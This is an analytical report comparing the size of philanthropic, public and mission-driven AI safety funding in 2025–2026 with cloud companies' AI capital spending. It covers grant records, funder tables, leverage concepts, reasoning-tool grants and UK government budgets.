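# How philanthropic and mission-driven AI funding compares in size with commercial AI investment

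## What is being compared, and in what units

Companies and their investors spend money to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sell access to them. Foundations, governments and some private investors fund AI safety, meaning research, policy work and training intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Some of them also fund reasoning tools, which are software that helps people weigh evidence, forecast, deliberate or coordinate.

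Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are the main hyperscalers, companies that build and run very large cloud data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their October guidance and puts their planned capital expenditure for 2026 at $720–740 billion. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, covers thirteen AI safety funders, which expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion in the same year. More than half of that is a single entry of $1 billion, which the bulletin elsewhere describes as money for catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI.

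How much a small funder can change next to spending on that scale depends partly on the kind of money each side spends, which varies among funders.

### Who pays, and for what

Foundations give away money that a donor has set aside, mostly to nonprofits, university groups and individual researchers. The largest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy mainly research where wealthy people might give and recommend grants, so most of the money they "move" belongs to other people. Governments fund research through programmes such as AI Forge, run jointly by the US defence research agency DARPA and the US National Science Foundation. It offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

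On the commercial side, venture investors buy shares in private companies that they expect to grow fast. Cloud companies buy buildings, chips and power equipment. AI laboratories, the companies that train the large models, pay for computing time and researchers. Much of the computing time comes from the cloud companies, so adding a laboratory's bills to a cloud company's capital spending counts some machines twice, once when the cloud company buys them and again when the laboratory rents them.

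Several funders belong on both sides of the comparison. Halcyon Futures makes seed grants of up to $3 million to nonprofits and venture investments of up to $5 million, sometimes more, in companies. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in an AI laboratory. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic and OpenAI all back the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Mission-driven companies are the hardest to classify. These are for-profit companies whose founders or investors say they exist partly to serve a public aim, such as AI safety. People disagree about which companies qualify, and a large investment in one of them can shift a total substantially.

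### What a dollar figure can mean

A stock is a sum held at one date, such as an endowment, and a flow is a sum spent over a period, such as a year's grants. It is easy to compare one with the other by mistake. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) compares $828 billion of planned capital spending by the four cloud companies and SpaceX with the market value of ExxonMobil, which is a stock, and with the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence in a year, which is a flow. Capital spending is a flow, so only the defence comparison is like for like. The same mistake is possible with grants. Manifund's database, Trace, records $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, with dated grants going back to 2007. Dividing one year's capital spending by that total would roughly halve the apparent gap, but only because the total covers nearly two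 decades of grants.

Promises complicate the comparison more than stocks do. A commitment is money promised, often over several years, and a disbursement is money paid out. Foreign aid statisticians have long had to distinguish the two. OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* defines a commitment as a firm written obligation backed by the necessary funds. Donors report a commitment to another country at its full amount, however many years the payments take.

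AI safety funders count the sums they announce in different ways. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to reporting that Manifund cites. Someone could quote any of these figures as what the foundation "gives", but only part of each concerns AI safety. The same month, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year.

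The cloud companies' figures have a similar weakness, because guidance is a forecast and not a contract. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion spent by the end of September 2026, and notes that Microsoft had just cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Still, with three-quarters of the year over, the companies' forecasts are much firmer than a seven-year pledge.

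A grant also differs from equity in that the recipient owes no repayment, whereas a buyer of equity receives a share of a company and may get back more than the purchase price. Coefficient Giving has an arrangement that fits neither description well. In October 2026 it said that by default it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies in which they invest, and instead donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bed nets. The same payment could therefore appear in a list of AI safety funding, a database of venture deals and the accounts of a malaria charity. The charity reports that Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

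Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which a company charges against profit over several years. Running costs, such as salaries and electricity, count against profit at once. If a company pays $6 billion for a data centre that lasts six years, it records $6 billion of capital expenditure in the first year but charges $1 billion against profit in each of the six. A grant that pays a researcher's salary buys one year of work. Comparing capital spending with grants therefore compares several years' use of an asset with roughly one year's labour, and when building speeds up, the gap looks wider than it would in a comparison of yearly costs. The company does still spend the cash, though. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the third quarter of 2026, four of the five big spenders spent more on capital than their operations brought in.

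Some gifts are goods or services rather than money. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, at Nvidia's own valuation. The OECD's rule values donated goods at their cost to the donor. *Revisiting leverage* (2018), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a different rule, which uses market value, the price at which the donor could have sold the goods. The two values can differ greatly if the donor has wide profit margins. Computing time also cannot pay a salary, so it is worth its full price only to a team that would have bought that much computing anyway. Manifund leaves the Nvidia pledge out of its table.

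Finally, a table of funders may count the same money twice when one funder gives to another. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Manifund warns of such double counting but expects the effect on its overall picture to be small.

### Agents and augmentation tools

Commercial money goes to more than one kind of product. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, such as one that receives a bug report and returns a finished repair. An augmentation tool is an AI system built to improve the work or judgement of a person who stays in charge, such as one that gathers the evidence for and against a forecast and leaves the analyst to set the number.

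Many products fall in between. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model's control over its own process and its use of software tools. Lassiter and Bent also describe a five-step scale on which AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) also treats autonomy as a spectrum, and describes assistance as when a person keeps control of the process and hands over only well-defined parts.

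Researchers disagree on what the spectrum measures. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend a system to run without its user, and separates this from the system's power to act. For example, a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy and less power than one that has many software tools but stops to ask for approval. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) instead defines autonomy as the most complex class of task that a system can reliably complete without help. By that definition, a product becomes more of an agent whenever its model improves, even if people use it the same way as before. The first definition works better for sorting investments, because an investor is paying for a design and can see beforehand whether the user is meant to stay in charge.

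Economists have proposed a third test, the effect on workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker AI*, define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, replied that he does not know what the term means and is not sure anyone does. A summary of his critique, AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), adds that a technology's effects on jobs result from millions of business decisions that no planner controls. This seems a sound objection to classifying spending by its effect on workers, because nobody knows that effect when the money is spent. It is a much weaker objection to a test based on who stays in charge.

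One reason someone who wants more augmentation tools might care how much money each kind of tool attracts is that they suspect markets undersupply them. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a longer working paper by Acemoglu and his co-authors, argues that misaligned incentives among firms and developers, path dependence and a widespread ideology in favour of automation may lead to underinvestment. At a panel that MIT Sloan reported on, Acemoglu said that technology companies' business models do not line up with strengthening workers.

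Another reason is timing. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the research organisation Forethought concedes that companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, and that nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades. But it expects that extra money and labour could bring some forward by weeks or months, and the less commercial ones by many months or even years. While AI is improving quickly, even a short lead could be enough for a capability that reduces a risk to arrive before the one that creates it. Forethought's later article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, argues that models were too weak for many reasoning tools two years earlier, but that several useful ones could now run on existing models, and the main obstacle is that nobody has done the development work. These are judgements rather than measurements, but if they are correct, a lack of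 money is holding back such tools today and is worth measuring.

Agents and augmentation tools can each be safe or dangerous. Forethought's list of helpful applications includes automated AI safety research, which is work for agents, and the organisation warns that people could come to rely on a reasoning tool that misleads them. Capital expenditure on data centres does not by itself show how much either category receives, because the same chips can serve both.

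### The funding ratio and three senses of leverage

A funding ratio is the number of commercial dollars for each philanthropic, public or mission-driven dollar over the same period, with both categories named. In the opening figures for 2026, four cloud companies plan about 390 to 400 dollars of capital spending for each dollar that thirteen safety funders expect to give. Adding SpaceX to the commercial total raises the ratio to about 450 without any change in what companies or funders plan to spend.

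It is tempting to read such a ratio as a measure of leverage, of how much a funder's dollar changes. The word has three senses:

- Effect per extra dollar: another $200,000 lets a small team release a forecasting tool six months sooner.
- Other people's dollars moved: a $1 million pilot persuades a government to put $5 million into a programme that it would otherwise have ignored.
- Share of total spending: the $64 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme for a few large donors, organised in 2026 is about 3.5% of the thirteen funders' expected giving, and under 0.01% of the four cloud companies' planned capital spending.

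A ratio of 400 to 1 is compatible with almost any effect per extra dollar. At the same ratio, an extra dollar may do much more in a field where a capable team is waiting for its first grant than in one that has already reached its absorptive capacity, the amount of money it can use well in a year given its people and organisations.

Measuring how much of other funders' money a grant has moved requires knowing what those funders would have done without it. GiveWell gives a hypothetical example in which a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. Counting everybody's costs equally gives $10 per life saved. Discounting the government's money by half, because its other use was worth roughly half as much, gives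 $7.50. GiveWell's preferred method counts only the charity's $5,000 and subtracts the 250 lives the government would otherwise have saved, which gives about $6.67. For the same events, the charity looks 50% more cost-effective under the last method than under the first.

Funding from one source can also displace funding from another, an effect that GiveWell calls "funging". GiveWell's *The fungibility question* uses the example of a malaria programme. GiveWell puts the chance that another large funder would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo, which is one important reason why it rates the programme far lower in Togo. Its staff acknowledge that these percentages are subjective guesses. Claims of leverage that ignore what other funders would have done can grow without limit. GiveWell points out that if 50 million people each gave a dollar on condition that all the others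 did, every one of them could claim to have moved 50 million dollars. Halcyon Futures reports that the organisations it launched have raised $500 million in follow-on funding, but this figure doesn't show how much of that money would have come anyway.

At a ratio of 400 to 1, the smaller side holds 1 part in 401, or about 0.25%, of the combined spending in the two categories being compared. This is not a funder's share of all AI spending, because venture investment, the laboratories' own budgets and most government research fall outside both categories.

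### The records

No single set of accounts covers all these payers. Six kinds of record each cover a part.

| Record | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Grant lists and funders' announcements | Who gave or promised how much for AI safety and reasoning tools, to whom, and when? |
| Public budgets | How much have governments set aside or awarded for AI safety research? |
| Company accounts and guidance | How much do the cloud companies spend on long-lived assets, and how much do they expect to spend? |
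| Deal databases | How much have investors paid for shares in private AI companies, and what do those companies sell? |
| Counts of people, papers and computing time | How large is the work itself, whatever it cost? |
| Histories of particular grants | What followed a small sum, and who else then paid? |

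## Grant records: AI safety and tools for human reasoning

No public body or charity keeps a complete list of AI safety grants, so any estimate of the total has to combine funders' databases, tax returns, announcements and job advertisements. These sources suggest that the same group of funders gave about $0.57 billion in 2025 and expects to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. But the 2026 figure includes many plans and multi-year promises, and safety groups will probably receive closer to $1 billion that year. Grants for reasoning tools total much less, perhaps $1 million to $26 million a year.

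### How a total is put together

The best evidence is a list of individual grants. Coefficient Giving publishes one for each of its funds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes its recommendations for each funding round. American charities also file Form 990, a public yearly tax return, but these returns appear late. The press did not report the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 figures until December 2026.

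Manifund built its Trace database from more than twenty such sources, including tax returns and announcements by grant recipients. It warns that AI does most of the sorting of grants by cause, sometimes wrongly, and that its totals for funders that don't report their donations are guesses. For example, Manifund can itemise only 9% of the $47 million it thinks has been given by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. Manifund estimates the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million in Trace but uses $40 million in its bulletin, citing private communications.

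Some plans appear only in job advertisements, where foundations have a reason to describe their plans at their most ambitious. The bulletin's $100 million figure for the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, comes from an August 2026 posting. Astralis said there that it had "mobilized" over $60 million and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. It also set a goal of $100 million in grants for 2027, so the 2026 figure may be money raised rather than money given. Longview Philanthropy's $200 million figure was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Longview now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

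Recipients' announcements can reveal grants that funders have not published, but adding them to the funders' lists can count the same money twice. The nonprofit research group FAR.AI reported over $30 million of commitments made during 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Manifund's table already includes three of the five principal supporters FAR.AI names (Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF), but not the Center for Security and Emerging Technology or an industry-backed AI Safety Fund. Without the size of each contribution, it is impossible to tell how much of the $30 million is missing from the table.

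A funder's own database may have gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects until it closed in August 2026. Its public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, but its parent organisation's payout chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million.

### Coefficient Giving's totals and largest grants

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder, so errors in its figures matter more than errors elsewhere. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

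This series covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other efforts to bring people into the field). It excludes biosecurity, for which Coefficient reports $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. By September, Coefficient expected its AI work alone to pass the $1 billion that Manifund lists for Coefficient's work on all catastrophic risks.

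Coefficient's public grant lists for its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and its GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund show different totals for the same years.

| Record | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's own series | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund, public list | $324.3m (189 grants) | $240.6m so far (75 grants) |
| GCR Opportunities Fund, public list | $85.0m (43 grants) | $46.3m so far (13 grants) |
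| The two public lists together | $409.3m | $286.9m so far |

For 2025, the combined lists exceed Coefficient's own total, probably because the second fund also pays for work outside AI. Manifund uses the combined figure. The lists also change after the year ends. In two weeks of September 2026, the GCR Opportunities total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, which suggests that Coefficient re-dates or reclassifies old grants as well as adding missing ones.

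For 2026, by contrast, the database understates Coefficient's giving, because grants are published some time after they are approved. Manifund names three approved grants that the database lacks: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding them brings the known total to about $527 million, roughly half of what Coefficient expects for the year. The database alone would suggest that Coefficient was giving less in 2026 than in 2025.

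The grants have also become larger. The average grant on the Navigating Transformative AI list rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, even with the largest grants excluded. Coefficient Giving says its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, received $68 million over three years, more than double the support it received in the previous four years.

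Two published figures for the funding of Redwood, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, differ. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described Redwood as running on a $36 million grant. A few days later, Coefficient put its support at over $70 million for two years. The smaller sum may be one year's share or an earlier grant.

Coefficient gives two main reasons for the increase. It thinks AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, and it wants safety organisations to grow before other donors' money arrives, since hiring and planning take time. It says it is mainly a shortage of its own staff time that prevents it from doing more. To save time, it has cut steps from its approval process, and it approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after a first conversation.

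AI safety is still only one of Coefficient's large causes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient's 2026 commitment to GiveWell-recommended charities at $1 billion, about the same as its commitments to AI safety. The commitment to those charities for 2026 to 2028 totals $4.5 billion.

### The sum, funder by funder

The first two columns of figures below come from Manifund's November 2026 table. The third replaces each target or estimate with a more cautious figure, usually the amount the funder had on record by November or, if there was none, the amount it gave in 2025. All sums are in millions of dollars.

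| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Cautious figure for 2026 | Basis for the cautious figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Its own statement in September |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 130 | Grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 60 | Repeat of 2025 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 | Repeat of 2025 |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | 100 | 60 | Money raised by August |
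| SFF | 35 | 64 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | 25 | Manifund's estimate in Trace |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 10 | Repeat of 2025 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 9 | Grants made by 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not known | 10 | 0 | Launched in September, no grants published |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 7 | Donations made by 1 November |
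| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | 2 | Payouts by the Long-Term Future Fund, which it replaced |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | **about 1,440** | |

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the expected total for 2026. The cautious column is probably too low for Longview, which has said it will give more than last year. The expected figure for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is a maximum, because it plans to give "up to" $100 million and its areas include animal welfare as well as AI.

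SFF has no endowment and organises rounds in which part-time recommenders study applications and advise wealthy donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was its donor from its start in 2019, and Dustin Moskovitz joined him in 2026. SFF reports annual totals of $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. In its main 2026 round it recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, more than twice the top of its estimate of $14–28 million.

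The increase at SFF came from the second donor, Moskovitz, who is funding $29.03 million of the main round. Tallinn is funding $34.10 million, close to the $34.33 million the fund recommended in total in 2025. Moskovitz also funds Coefficient, so SFF's growth isn't evidence of a new source of money for safety work.

SFF's figures are recommendations, and some change before payment. The main round's total fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the announcement. In October SFF withdrew one recommendation because it objected to the grantee's public statements, although an earlier, faster grant to the same person had already gone out. In an independent tally of the 2025 recommendations, about $29 million was for AI and most of the rest was for biosecurity and a mixture of smaller causes.

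### Regranting, gaps and multi-year promises

Public information gives a rough limit on the double counting in Manifund's table. BlueDot's $11 million of grants could all come from Coefficient's support for BlueDot. AISTOF gave about $3 million through Manifund's platform in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund is putting about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme similar to SFF's.

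The largest possible overlap involves Moskovitz. If Coefficient's billion includes his $29 million for SFF and the roughly $5 million that Lightcone listed for him in July, the table counts that money twice. Neither side says whether the billion includes it. Lightcone's July list accounted for only about $24 million of the $45 million it now expects to grant, and some of the rest could also come from funders elsewhere in the table. Together, these possible overlaps total at most about $70 million, under 4% of the expected total. Overlap with Longview is harder to check, because a donor who follows its advice might give through Astralis or another pooled fund.

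The table also has gaps. Manifund leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025. It also has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which says it raised and paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or about $20 million a year. Including both would raise the 2025 total to about $0.59 billion. Replacing the $409 million from Coefficient's lists with the $351 million that Coefficient itself reports would lower the total to about $0.51 billion. Either way, the 2025 figure is much more reliable than the 2026 figure.

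Multi-year grants make the largest difference. Coefficient's commitments to Redwood and Epoch AI come to $138 million, of which about $80 million is for years after the first if the payments are equal. Coefficient does not publish an average length for its grants, but two simple cases show how much the length matters:

- If every commitment were paid in equal parts over two years, starting in the year of the promise, Coefficient would pay out half of 2026's $1 billion and half of 2025's $351 million, or about $675 million.
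- With three equal parts, it would pay a third of the commitments made in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, or about $505 million.

Payments fall far below commitments because commitments are growing so fast. If commitments stopped growing, payments would catch up within two or three years.

The other twelve funders' conservative figures add up to about $440 million, or about $375 million after the largest plausible deduction for double counting. With Coefficient's payments added, safety groups would receive roughly $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion in 2026. This is still about twice the 2025 total, which includes some multi-year grants. The 2026 estimate is approximate because the other funders also make multi-year grants and few publish the terms.

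### The OpenAI Foundation

The total can change by hundreds of millions of dollars depending on which figure is used for the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation was a small donor until recently. Its grants came to $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

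Almost all of the money the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025 had little to do with AI safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations for work such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. Manifund therefore records the foundation's AI safety funding for 2025 as zero.

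In March 2026 the foundation promised much more, $1 billion, according to the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (2026). It counts approved grant agreements towards this goal, whether or not it has paid them. In early December 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of *New York Times* reporting, put approvals over the previous eight months at $1 billion and payments at several hundred million dollars. So the foundation appears to have reached its goal by its own definition, with much of the money still unpaid.

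The foundation's programme closest to AI safety is "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models but also protection against biological and cyber attacks, and AI's effects on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in this programme, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them.

| What is counted | Programmes covered | Sum |
|---|---|---|
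| AI resilience grants with published recipients, 1 November | AI resilience | none |
| Grants being finalised in June | AI resilience | over $130m |
| Manifund's estimate for 2026 | AI safety | $250m |
| Payments by late September | All | nearly $200m |
| Commitments announced by late September | All | $815m |
| Approvals in the eight months to early December | All | $1bn |

Manifund's total for 2026 would be $1.60 billion if it counted nothing from the OpenAI Foundation and $2.60 billion if it counted the full $1 billion of approvals. For the foundation's AI safety commitments, a figure between $130 million and $250 million seems most defensible, though the lower end already includes some biosecurity work and the upper end is a guess. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reports that the foundation also set aside $250 million in May to study AI's effects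 on jobs and the economy, a separate programme from the grants Manifund is trying to estimate.

EconoTimes reports that the foundation's holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. This is the value of assets held at one date, and most of it depends on the market value of a single company. The foundation gave $41 million in 2025, about 0.02% of that value.

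### Growth since 2017

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism community, which includes both charities, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million.

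According to a 2023 overview of the field, Coefficient gave about $73 million in AI safety grants in 2022, SFF about $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million. The FTX Future Fund gave an estimated $20–32 million before it closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Together, the four funders gave about $105–117 million.

The overview also estimates what AI companies spent on their own safety work, by multiplying guesses at the size of their safety teams by the cost per employee. The estimate is about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Manifund's table contains no such item, so comparing the overview's wider total with the recent figures would understate the growth in grants.

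Counting only grants, the total rose about fivefold between 2022 and 2025, or roughly 70% a year. The annual growth rate from the 2017 estimate to 2025 was almost the same. These figures probably overstate growth a little, because recent compilers cover more funders and have better databases than earlier ones.

However, better record-keeping can't explain most of the growth, because Coefficient's own AI safety giving grew similarly. It rose from about $73 million in 2022 to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, though the categories may not match exactly. Among other established funders, SFF gave about the same in 2025 as in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund's giving fell from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025. Until 2026, therefore, the growth came largely from Coefficient and its two main donors.

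### Counting wider public-interest programmes

Foundations also fund AI work that has public aims but is not mainly meant to prevent serious harm from advanced systems. Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations, has pledged $500 million over five years. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, which would raise the expected 2026 total by about 5%, to $1.95 billion. Counting the whole pledge in 2026 would instead raise the total by 27%.

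The Gates Foundation's programme is larger. The Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026) reports a two-year pledge, with 40% each for education and health care, and 10% each for agriculture and digital work such as collecting language data. One aim is to improve speech recognition in languages such as Yoruba, where AI tools fail more than ten times as often as in English. This spending makes AI more useful to people companies have neglected, but it funds little or no AI safety research.

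The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are even further from AI safety. The foundation announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). Recipients can choose whether to use AI tools.

A broader total for 2026 would add $100 million for Humanity AI and $500 million for a year of the Gates programme, and would replace Manifund's $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation with the full $1 billion of approvals. The result is about $3.2 billion, 1.7 times the expected total for AI safety. This overstates 2026 funding, because Gates made the pledge only in September. The broader total would suit a comparison of all charitable spending on AI with all commercial spending, but it is a much poorer measure of safety funding, because most of the added money is for schools, clinics, jobs and community groups.

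### Grants for reasoning tools

No funder publishes a total for reasoning tools, and most grant databases don't have a category for them, so an estimate has to start from individual programmes. The clearest case is the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which ran for 12 weeks from July to October 2025. The foundation, a nonprofit that helps start new organisations, invited researchers and software builders to develop AI tools that help people understand complex situations and coordinate.

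The foundation gave 30 fellows stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 each, or $0.75 million to $1.5 million in total. This paid for about seven person-years of work. The full cost was higher, because fellows also had a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from experts. The foundation offered some of them further support after the programme, including help with starting an organisation, but the cost of that support can't be determined from the stipends.

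On 1 November 2026, the prediction market company Manifold Markets said that donors using Lightcone Commons had decided to grant it $275,000. Prediction markets let people trade on the outcome of future events, and the prices serve as forecasts. SFF also funds some forecasting work, but in 2025 forecasting was one of several small causes, including longevity and mathematics, that together received only about $2 million.

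SFF's 2026 round for human self-enhancement and empowerment may matter more. The fund planned to give $2–4 million, probably only part of it to software that helps people reason, and had not published the results by 1 November. SFF's advance estimates have also been unreliable. It expected to give $2–4 million in the Freedom Track of its main round but recommended $31.22 million.

The most uncertain item is Macroscopic's programme on reason and democracy, one of its five grant areas. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across the five but does not say how it divides the money. An equal share would be $20 million, but a grant for democratic institutions might not involve any software.

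| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Foundation stipends, 2025 | $0.75m | $1.5m |
| Manifold Markets grant, 2026 | $0.275m | $0.275m |
| SFF empowerment round, 2026 | $0 | $4m |
| Macroscopic's reason and democracy programme, 2026 | $0 | $20m |
| **Total** | **about $1m** | **about $26m** |

The table mixes two years, so it gives the likely scale of annual giving rather than a total for either year. Nearly everything above $6 million depends on the assumption about Macroscopic. The low figure is about 0.05% of the $1.85 billion that safety funders expect to give in 2026, and the high figure is about 1.4%.

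The sum omits several likely contributions, including any later fellowship rounds, the Cosmos Institute's grants and recent grants to Elicit, a tool that helps researchers find and summarise papers. One of these could considerably change a year's total. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund awarded $5 million to Ought, the nonprofit then building Elicit, more than three times the highest estimate for the 2025 stipends.

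The definition of support for reasoning affects the estimates as much as the missing grants do. Epoch AI publishes data and analysis that help people judge how fast AI is advancing, and its grant from Coefficient averages about $23 million a year. Including that grant would nearly double the high estimate and multiply the low one by more than twenty. The narrower definition excludes Epoch because its main products are data and research rather than software for weighing evidence. A funder who cares mainly about better public judgement might reasonably include it.

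## Public budgets: government money for AI safety research

Manifund's table of thirteen funders includes no governments. Identifiable public money for AI safety in Britain and the United States comes to about $93 million for 2026, roughly a tenth of what safety groups will probably receive from those thirteen funders that year. Nearly 90% of the public money is the budget of one British institute. The true public total is higher, because several government programmes that fund safety research have no separate figure for it.

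### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models and studies how to reduce the risks they pose. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and does much of its work in-house. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) says the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a total of £240 million over those four years. The department says this will maintain current operations, although a flat sum buys less each year as prices rise. It also warns that it may move money between years, so actual spending may differ from the plan.

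The British financial year runs from April to March, so calendar 2026 covers a quarter of one budget and three-quarters of the next, for a total of £61.5 million. That is about $83 million at the October 2026 exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The £240 million planned for the institute covers the four years after 2025/26, at £60 million a year. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million but wrongly says it "got" the £240 million in 2025.

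In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, though it gives three years for a smaller sum for a new economics institute. If the government spread the £120 million over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year, or about $134 million. If the government provided it all in one year, the institute's budget for that year would be £180 million. The estimate for 2026 includes none of the £120 million.

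### Safety money inside larger AI budgets

Governments often announce safety money as part of a much larger AI budget. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's £240 million was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the AI industry and the use of AI. The institute's share was 12%. The rest included up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, and funding for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes that resource as free public computing for researchers, businesses and start-ups.

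| Purpose | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing and research: AI Security Institute, before the October 2026 addition | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| AI research in general: UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | £1.6bn | 2026 to 2030 |
| Support for AI companies: Sovereign AI Unit, before later additions | up to £500m | not stated |
| Computing capacity: supercomputer at Edinburgh University | up to £750m | not stated |

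Greenberg, writing for the news site Digit, reports the figure for UKRI, Britain's largest public research funder, and the legal news service Out-Law reports the supercomputer figure. Some of this money helps safety research, since UKRI backs the Alignment Project and safety researchers can apply for public computing time. But the supercomputer will serve scientists in every field, and most of UKRI's AI money is for making AI more capable or more widely used. Counting all £1.6 billion as safety funding would overstate UKRI's contribution by an unknown but probably very large factor.

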